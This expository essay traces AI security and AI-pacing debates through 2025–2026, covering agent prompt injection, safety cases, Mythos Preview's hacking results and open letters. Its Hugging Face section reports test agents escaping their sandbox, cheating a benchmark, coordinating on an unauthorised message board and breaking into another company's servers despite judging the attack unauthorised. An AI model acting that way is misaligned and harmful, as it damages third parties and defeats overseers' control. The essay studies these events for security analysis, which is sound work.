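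Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, a machine transcript of the talk, records three emergency requests Whittaker made of operating-system makers. She wanted them to "press pause" and stop reckless deployment, to keep agents out of any app whose developer had not opted in, and to show users in plain language what an agent had done. She meant a pause in putting agents into operating systems, and did not ask anyone to stop training models.

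Whittaker admitted that these measures would not fix the underlying problem. A company can limit an agent to email, but the agent then has little in common with the general-purpose helper advertised. The company can also make the agent ask permission at every step, which Whittaker compared to website cookie notices that most people dismiss without reading.

She also questioned whether agents worked well enough to be worth the risk. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.95 and a task has 30 steps, the chance of getting them all right is

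0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one, so better models would weaken this objection. They would not necessarily be safer with a stranger's email. An agent that carries out every step perfectly might carry out the stranger's steps perfectly too.

Other security writers of the period took a similar view. Krebs (2026), for example, described isolation as a core rule for securing agents, so that whoever runs an agent controls who and what can communicate with it. Whittaker continued to criticize agents in 2026, telling a Davos audience in January that they were "perilous" for secure apps, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*.

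### The safety engineer's rule

Schneier and Whittaker did not specify how a company would know when an agent was ready for use. Safety engineers' rule for this puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that a system is safe before anyone relies on it.

The developer usually makes a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It starts with what the system is for and where it will operate. Engineers then list the hazards, work out what could cause each one, and explain what prevents it or limits the damage. An independent assessor or regulator looks for gaps. The amount of evidence needed depends on what could go wrong, so a film recommender needs far less than a car's brakes.

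Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer with experience in the nuclear industry. Her 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues for applying a concept from automated driving to AI. The concept is the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is intended to work. Without that description, assessors can't list the hazards properly, because the same wrong answer might be harmless in a quiz and fatal in a hospital. Khlaaf also warned against equating alignment with safety, since a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt someone.

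Under this rule, a company that wanted Ana's assistant to send email unsupervised would have to show that no incoming message could make it send something she didn't want. If Schneier is right, no company can show that at present. A company could much more easily make the case for an assistant that drafts replies for Ana to send herself, so the rule would allow that product while delaying the unsupervised one.

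The rule is hardest to meet for general-purpose models, because developers sell them for almost any use. A developer could fairly object that nobody can write a safety case for every use. Khlaaf's approach implies that the developer should then say which uses it can vouch for. That would be a large change for companies whose main selling point is that one model can do everything.

### The protein designers' commitments

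In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins published a set of commitments for their field. David Baker of the University of Washington, who won a share of that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins, was among the leaders. The methods that produce new medicines and vaccines could in principle also help someone design a harmful protein. The signers still judged that the benefits of the current technology far outweighed the risks, and they did not propose a pause.

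The signers' most concrete promise was to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Making a protein designed on a computer normally begins with ordering DNA, so screening can catch a dangerous order whichever program produced the design. The signers also promised to help improve screening, assess the risks of their AI systems, avoid research likely to cause overall harm and report worrying practices.

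The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties. They cover only the people who signed, who were probably the least likely to cause trouble, and someone with bad intentions could look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening also works best on sequences that resemble known hazards, but these tools are meant to design new proteins. A pause would have stopped the signers' own research, so they also had an interest in the outcome.

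Even so, protein designers had a better place to intervene than most users of AI, because a physical step separates the computer's output from any harm, and a small number of companies control much of that step. When biologists halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, the laboratory work itself was the danger. An email agent acts entirely in software, in a fraction of a second. The nearest equivalent to the physical step in protein design is to have a person approve each message before it is sent, but that adds the delay people buy agents to avoid.

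### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the March 2023 letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which applied the burden of proof to building a system as well as using it. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would end only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the plan has "strong public buy-in". It had more than 700 signers at its release, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*, and later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

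Several prominent signers had technical backgrounds outside alignment research. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, both Nobel laureates, and Steve Wozniak, the engineer who co-founded Apple. Geoffrey Hinton, who made his name in neural networks, also signed, but his public warnings about losing control of AI belong to the alignment argument. The announcement names no cryptographer or working computer-security researcher. The physicists' signatures show that concern had spread beyond the AI field, but nothing in the announcement suggests that theirs came from their work in physics.

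Whittaker's December talk helps explain why a security specialist might have stayed out of the campaign against superintelligence. She complained that AI companies were making "wild" claims about superhuman machines, which encouraged people to trust agents they ought to distrust. Someone who holds that view could see the campaign as more publicity for the companies. That doesn't make the campaign wrong, and a person can worry about both superintelligence and today's agents.

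Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who helped advise on the 2023 letter, signed the text but read it more mildly. He said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His reading is reasonable, although the word "prohibition" in the text seems to contradict it. On this reading, Russell was asking for the safety engineer's rule that developers must show a technology is safe before they can proceed. Governments apply a similar rule to the sale of new drugs, and few people would call that a ban on medicine.

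His reading fits the condition about scientific consensus better than the one about public buy-in. A system could pass every safety test and still lack public support, and the prohibition would then remain. Drug regulators also let companies develop and test a medicine before approving it. Under the statement, scientists would have to agree that superintelligence could be built safely before anyone built it, relying on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official at the US National Security Council, said such a technology "must not be unleashed" until its developers know that it cannot escape human control. "Unleashed" could mean built or released.

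The institute did not precisely define what it wanted to prohibit. Hardin describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement's preamble, as reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to "essentially all cognitive tasks", which is a higher bar. A developer also can't be sure before a training run what the finished model will be able to do. To enforce the prohibition, governments would probably have to choose a measurable limit short of superintelligence. The 2023 letter had not solved this problem either.

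The institute also did not set a level of support that would count as public buy-in. It released a survey of 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) described the 64% as people who wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI development, a much broader request. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo, including those who were unsure.

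The statement comes closest to calling for a pause, but it would apply at a far higher level of capability than in 2023. The institute presented its position as an alternative to slowing AI development, and said it wanted controllable tools for health, energy and education. A company that agreed with the statement could keep training its next model, provided it did not expect that model to be superintelligent.

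### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Yann LeCun of Meta thought language models were overrated and heading for a technical dead end, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would have little to prohibit for some time. But his forecast covers only language models, and a different kind of system could still prove dangerous.

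Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had criticised the 2023 letter, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, so they accepted that AI could transform society. But they expected this to take decades, because researchers have to improve the methods, companies have to turn them into products, and people and institutions have to change how they work. They argued that the last stage is slow however capable the models become, and slowest in uses where mistakes can kill people.

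Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. They pointed out that a model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters and other downstream defences are a better place to stop fraud than the model itself. They opposed keeping powerful models in a few hands because such limits are hard to enforce and create single points of failure. They recommended keeping AI systems under human control through familiar security practices such as monitoring and least privilege.

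Their position on agents is therefore close to Schneier and Whittaker's. A company that followed their advice would not give Ana's assistant unlimited access to her accounts. They differ from the signers of the October statement, who think one system could become so capable that ordinary safeguards fail.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members expect very rapid progress, replied in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argued that people were already adopting AI unusually fast, because anyone can open a chatbot without waiting for an employer to reorganise. It also argued that AI might speed up AI research inside laboratories. Models could then become far more capable before the rest of the economy had absorbed earlier ones, and slow adoption by hospitals or law firms would not prevent this.

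The reply about laboratories is the more serious one for Narayanan and Kapoor, because their evidence for slow change comes mainly from how technologies spread through society. The reply doesn't show that AI will speed up its own development enough to escape human control. Later in 2025, members of both camps published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, agreeing that alignment was an unsolved problem and that today's AI systems should not control critical systems. They still disagreed about how soon much more capable AI would arrive.

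That disagreement matters for resilience because defences take time to build. AT&T did not close the flaw in its telephone network until the 1980s, but it could afford to lose some revenue in the meantime. A hospital or power company whose agent acts on a stranger's instructions may not be able to wait for a fix, which is why Schneier and Whittaker wanted to delay deployment.

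## April to August 2026: AI that finds and uses software flaws

In 2017 Adi Shamir did not expect AI to find previously unknown software flaws. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of such flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Shamir had worried in 2023 that criminals would use chatbots to trick people, but a model like Mythos could help them break into computers directly.

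### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples of flaws that developers had already repaired. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

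Anthropic explained that such flaws survive because few people have the skill to find them. That shortage of skill had protected a lot of old software. Mythos Preview found flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance, and also wrote many exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack. An attacker with access to a similar model would need much less expertise than before.

Anyone could check the three repaired flaws. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. The code can't be used to reconstruct the document, but any change to the document would produce a different code, so once Anthropic released the details, readers could confirm that it had written them in April. The hashes didn't show that the flaws were serious or that there were thousands of them, so on both points people had to trust Anthropic, which hoped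 to sell the technology.

### The British test

The UK government's AI Security Institute provided some outside evidence in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It first gave the model capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

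Each of those exercises tests a single skill, whereas a real attack combines many steps. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

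Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. A result of three out of ten is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. But an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the early failures might alert somebody. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but that its performance against good defences was not yet known. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* went too far in reporting that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks, because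 the institute had not tested it on one.

The model also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer network before reaching that equipment. In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten in April, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in April.

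### Deciding who could use it

Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software. The partners were to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

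Anthropic did not present this staged release as a reason to develop AI more slowly. It wrote that the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI, and it hoped to offer equally capable models widely once it could block their most dangerous outputs. But it also thought that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. If both estimates are right, a head start of a few months isn't enough, and defenders need either much faster repairs or slower progress in AI. In April Anthropic asked only for faster repairs, and Amodei called for a slowdown five months later.

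Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the decision to restrict the model to security researchers sounded necessary to him. His opinion carries some weight because he had spent years pointing out security problems in AI companies' products.

One argument against holding the model back was that it might not be very dangerous to anyone with decent defences. The British results did not rule this out, but many hospitals and small firms lack such defences. A second argument is that a restriction by one company soon loses its value. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's April result within weeks, so Anthropic alone could not have kept such abilities out of circulation for long. Still, even a short head start is worth having if defenders use it to repair flaws, and a general release in April would have given attackers the model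 on the same day as defenders.

The US government then imposed its own restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that Anthropic had suspended two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls before restoring access. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because officials thought its abilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

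These measures restricted the release of models but not their training, so they did not cover models that developers used only internally. In July, one of these internal models took part in a serious break-in.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July that an unidentified attacker had broken into part of its systems, using AI agents throughout. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

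OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing this. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit flaws in programs and retrieve a hidden answer from each. The agents escaped their isolated test environment through a flaw in software connecting it to the internet, and searched for solutions on other companies' systems.

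Most of the agents had already obtained their answers by cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they kept going because they had read about the test online and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into another company did not improve the agents' scores.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reported for Redwood that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages on a board they had set up without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol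 accounted for roughly 5%.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, according to OpenAI's full incident report. They gained complete control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories, and took passwords and keys for other parts of the system. They also used exposed login details to get into four accounts on other services, and gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers.

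The harm was small compared with what that access would have allowed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets. Many other companies download these files, and an altered one could have spread the attack to them. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed the police. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data.

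OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw some of them using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services and caused it to fail. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders who handled that failure did not realise agents had been communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

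After the attack, OpenAI shut down the research model, encrypted it and restricted access. It also isolated its tests more strictly and delayed some training runs. Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities. In August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised to pace capabilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up.

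These commitments were unusual for a company that had been racing to build more capable models. But OpenAI alone would decide when its safeguards had fallen behind, and it had also decided in June that the test could continue.

The outside investigation can't show whether OpenAI's controls were adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and most of the attack on OpenAI's own computers. The agreement also left out the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the damage. The investigators took no payment and received about 1,300 records of the agents' work, so their account of what the agents did is fairly strong evidence. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff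 knew and when.

OpenAI drew lessons for both security and alignment. The agents' written reasoning shows that some had identified the attack as probably unauthorised before carrying on, which is a failure of alignment. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' aims made little difference to the company that had to rebuild its machines. A security engineer would ask why a test meant to be sealed off could reach the internet, and why nobody stopped it after the first alarm.

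### When safeguards block the defenders

Hugging Face's staff had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first gave the log to leading commercial models, which refused much of the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Fortune later identified the models as Anthropic's.

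The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run on their own computers. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) identifies its maker as the Chinese company Z.ai. The staff used the model to finish in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. Because they ran it themselves, the stolen passwords in the log never left the company.

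Security staff elsewhere took this as evidence that restrictions can hinder defenders. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Randolph Barr, the head of security at Cequence Security, described an asymmetry in which the attacking agents had no restrictions but the people investigating them did.

The attack is weaker evidence for the objection than it first seemed. When Hugging Face described an attacker bound by no usage policy, it did not yet know that the attack came from a test by OpenAI, which had deliberately removed the safeguards. The incident therefore doesn't show that criminals could already get an equally capable model without safeguards. But it does show that an investigator can lose access to a model's help when it is urgently needed.

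Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose a capable model and have it running on their own machines before an attack. That is reasonable advice for a company with plenty of computers, but a reader who replied to the announcement asked what smaller organisations were supposed to do. Another reader answered that four small AI computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2. A local clinic is unlikely to have those computers or anyone who knows how to use them.

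AI companies responded by giving approved defenders models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack. Anthropic had promised in April to let security professionals apply for such access, and in October it launched an expanded programme with three tiers. This works better than removing safeguards for everybody, because a company can check who an applicant is, which a model can't do. But it only helps those who applied in advance. Hugging Face's intruder moved through its systems over a weekend, which would have left little time to apply.

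Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder, wanted wider access. In a comment that OpenAI published with its disclosure, he called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company depends on people sharing models openly, so it would benefit. The drawback is that some attackers would also get any model that every defender could download. Whether open-weight models help defenders more than attackers probably depends on how capable the models are. GLM-5.2's ability to read a log of the attack doesn't show that it could have carried out the attack.

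### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They used "automated AI development" to mean AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems. Many signers thought this could soon make progress too fast for people to supervise.

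The statement had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It had 1,224 when the blogger thezvi wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the website user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day, when it had 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. Of these, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Many evidently did not work on alignment, because the list includes specialists in robotics and computer hardware as well as recruiters, salespeople and a labour economist. But hundreds of entries give only an employer or the title "Member of Technical Staff", which could describe almost any researcher or engineer, so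 no one could use the list to calculate what share of signers came from outside alignment research.

At least nine of the named signers had jobs in security, including Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, and Ilia Shumailov, an AI security scientist at Meta. Some of the people without a detailed title may also do security work. The signatures show that some people who protect these companies' systems wanted a way to slow down. But these signers are all insiders, so their signatures don't show what security researchers elsewhere thought.

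Dawn Song, the computer security researcher who signed the 2023 extinction statement, was by now a vice-president at Meta. In her comment on the statement, she drew partly on her own field, citing tests including ExploitGym, which OpenAI's agents had tried to cheat, as evidence that AI agents could find and exploit flaws in real software. She still called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary, but she wanted governments and researchers to design it in advance because they would probably design it badly in a crisis.

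Other signers disagreed about whether that time had come. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate to slow the race. David Clyde, also of OpenAI, feared every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought that a badly planned attempt to slow AI could do more harm than good. The statement contains a request for tools but no call for a pause, partly because these four could not all have signed such a call.

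The other main reason is competition. Suppose two laboratories would both prefer to slow down together. If only one slows down, it may lose customers and staff to its rival, and the most capable models will arrive at nearly the same time anyway, so both keep going. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which two parties acting separately in their own interests both end up worse off. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarised the signers' case similarly: no company or country can slow things down alone.

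Asking companies to promise to slow down doesn't solve this, because neither laboratory can be sure the other is complying. They would need a way to measure progress and check each other's work, and rules for what happens if someone cheats. Stephanie Chan of Google also mentioned antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. These obstacles explain why the signers turned to a government. The 2023 letter had asked for a verifiable pause before anyone had built a way to verify one, and three years later people inside the companies were asking for that first.

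That makes the statement more practical than the 2023 letter but much less demanding. It does not require signers' employers to change what they are doing, which may be why so many executives signed. It also does not specify when to use the tools or who would decide. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but wrote that people needed a much clearer idea of what "pace" meant.

Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned about the likely mistake of regulating only public models. Companies may then keep their most capable systems private, he wrote, and "we may slow access without slowing the frontier". The export controls had restricted that kind of access. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a private model, which supports his view that rules would have to cover what companies build and run internally.

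### The August letter on cyber defence

On 27 August, the day after OpenAI published its report on the attack, more than 100 companies released a different letter. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Visa, Mastercard and the security company CrowdStrike. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) also lists banks and insurers among them. Unlike the July statement, which came from individual employees, this letter came from the companies themselves.

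The companies warned that attacks using AI would become far more common and sophisticated, and that there was "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". They thought organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They were particularly worried about hospitals, water treatment plants and the equipment that carries internet traffic.

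The letter asks organisations to make cyber defence "an immediate leadership priority" and to fix the weaknesses in their software, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports. It asks governments to coordinate the response and help pay for it. It also asks AI companies to provide their best models to organisations such as hospitals and infrastructure providers, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). The letter's requests are for faster defence, whereas the employees had asked for a way to slow AI down and had been thinking mainly about automated research.

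Some of the companies would profit from stronger defences, since security firms sell them and AI firms sell the models that find the flaws. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, points out that the warning followed several cases in which AI models had escaped their tests and broken into other organisations. The companies responsible for those models were now asking others to prepare. Their advice is still sound, because old flaws are dangerous even without AI, and an organisation that repairs them is safer whether or not AI development slows.

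The length of the window depends on how quickly defenders can repair their systems, which takes longer than finding the flaws, and on how quickly attackers get better models. The letter's requests address the speed of repair. The AI companies that signed it also have considerable influence over how quickly attackers get better models, since they decide how fast to train new models and when to release them. Altman had already talked in July about pacing AI so that society had time to harden. A security specialist who accepted the letter's warning could reasonably ask its signers to pace AI development as well.

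The companies had a reason to concentrate on defence. OpenAI expected other developers' models, including open-weight ones, to have similar abilities soon. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down and the others did not, hospitals might gain only a little time, and they would still have to fix the software flaws.

Giving hospitals the best models will not be enough either. Anthropic's April partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, which have engineers who can test a patch before installing it. A small hospital may have two people looking after all its computers, and it can't easily switch off a patient monitor to update the software. A model could find more flaws than those two people have time to fix.

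## September and October 2026: the mathematicians' letter to the Royal Society

Twelve days after the companies' letter on cyber defence, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Eight days later, 42 mathematicians told the president of the Royal Society that AI had become an emergency. They were alarmed by AI's progress in their own subject and had no special knowledge of hospital computers or biological weapons, so the weight of their warning depends on how much that progress reveals about AI's other abilities.

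### What mathematicians had seen

In May an OpenAI model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about unit distances, as Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* recounts. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n.

The September result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water move:

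∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force acting on it. Engineers routinely compute approximate solutions to these equations. But nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer to this question, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

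OpenAI answered that a singularity can form. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the result needs a smooth outside force and that the case without one is still open. The institute's official wording allows such a force, so the result would count as a solution if it holds up.

Thousands of AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it had begun training the model only eleven days before the announcement. Aaronson estimated that the computing cost at least $15 million, and thought that probably nobody had yet read and understood the 166-page solution.

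How much credit the model deserves is disputed. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had published results about similar equations, also obtained with help from AI. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken up the problem after hearing about their research and had copied their approach. OpenAI denied having had any access to their work. According to Point.md's *Cei mai importanți matematicieni din lume au declarat că IA reprezintă o*, Buckmaster did not claim that the company had used drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Both sides agree that all of this work built on a method developed by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The result is therefore better evidence that the model can carry through a difficult human idea than that it can think of one unaided.

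### What a machine-checked proof establishes

OpenAI said it had also checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying proofs, and that this took another 17 hours. To use Lean, someone writes the theorem in a formal language in which every term has an exact definition, then writes the argument as a series of steps. A small core program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it rejects invalid steps that a tired referee might accept as plausible. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and anyone who has the files can repeat it.

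Barring a bug in the core program, a successful check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it means what its readers think. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because those can't be negative. Someone who forgets this can write a valid proof of a different theorem from the one they intended. An expert therefore still has to read the definitions and the final statement, though not necessarily the proof steps.

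Checking a proof also doesn't show that anybody understands it. In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman imagined a 10-billion-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Problem. A machine might be able to verify it, but no human could read it in a lifetime. Bachman asked whether mathematicians should reject such a proof and, if not, what they should do with it.

### The letter to Paul Nurse

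The 42 signers, all fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, sent their letter on 16 September. They wrote that in three months the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from performing at roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions (Luckhurst, 2026, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*). They said the models now matched the best humans in many parts of mathematics, and they saw a significant chance that the models would become superhuman just as quickly.

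The signers thought it "highly likely" that the same systems were comparably strong outside mathematics, in cybersecurity, the control of autonomous weapons, the development of biological and chemical agents, and targeted misinformation, and were improving as fast there. They therefore refused to dismiss warnings of human extinction from former employees of AI companies. One such employee, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic and put the chance of extinction by the end of the decade at 10%, according to Times Higher Education. The signers feared that by the time the danger was obvious to the public, "it may be too late to act".

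The signers asked the Society to "use its influence to convey this view to government and the media". They did not ask for a pause, a slowdown or a limit on releases, so a minister who accepted that there was an emergency would still not know what they wanted done about it. Since they were extremely concerned about the pace of AI, they presumably wanted it to be slower, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a few days earlier.

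The 42 signers expected their motives to be questioned, so they declared that they had no significant involvement with AI companies. In the post that announced the letter, Green wrote that people often respond to warnings about AI by asking whether they are "just hype from the AI companies or a desire to protect their interests". The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. In June the Leiden Declaration had accused AI developers of having a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products could do, an incentive the signers did not share.

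The mathematicians were independent, but they relied on OpenAI for some of their evidence. A mathematician can judge a finished proof, but only OpenAI knew how its internal model had found this one, how much its staff had helped and how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

The weakest step in the letter's argument is the one from mathematics to weapons. According to The Straits Times, the Leiden Declaration had said that AI companies' publicity can mislead people by treating success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a model's general reasoning ability. The September signers made a similar inference, although they meant it as a warning. Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems* quotes Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, making the same inference. He said that a model capable of solving Navier–Stokes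 "will be capable of doing lots of other things".

The inference is stronger for some fields than for others. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn reliably which ones worked. Breaking into software is similar, since an attack either gains access or doesn't. The signers' guess about software was almost certainly right, but the British tests and the intrusion into Hugging Face had already provided more direct evidence. The inference is weaker for biological agents, because someone has to make and test them in a laboratory, which is slow, and skill at proving theorems is little evidence that a model could help with that.

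The signers knew most about how fast the models were improving. They had watched the models overtake their own students within a few months, and they did not stand to profit from saying so.

### The Society's response

Almost 200 researchers had signed by the following day. *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), a companion document, invited other mathematicians to add their support. Luckhurst reports that about 500 eventually did.

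Nurse does not appear to have published a reply, and there is no sign that the Society declared an emergency. On 29 October it hosted a meeting called Mathematics in the Age of AI, organised by Green and Jon Keating, both of the University of Oxford. About 300 people filled the Society's London headquarters and at least 700 more took part online. Green opened by saying that mathematics could be entering a golden age but that "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*.

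Luckhurst doubted that the signers had had a conference in mind. The conference let mathematicians discuss their future, and some talks covered recent progress in number theory. But the letter had asked the Society to speak to people outside mathematics about dangers that have little to do with number theory.

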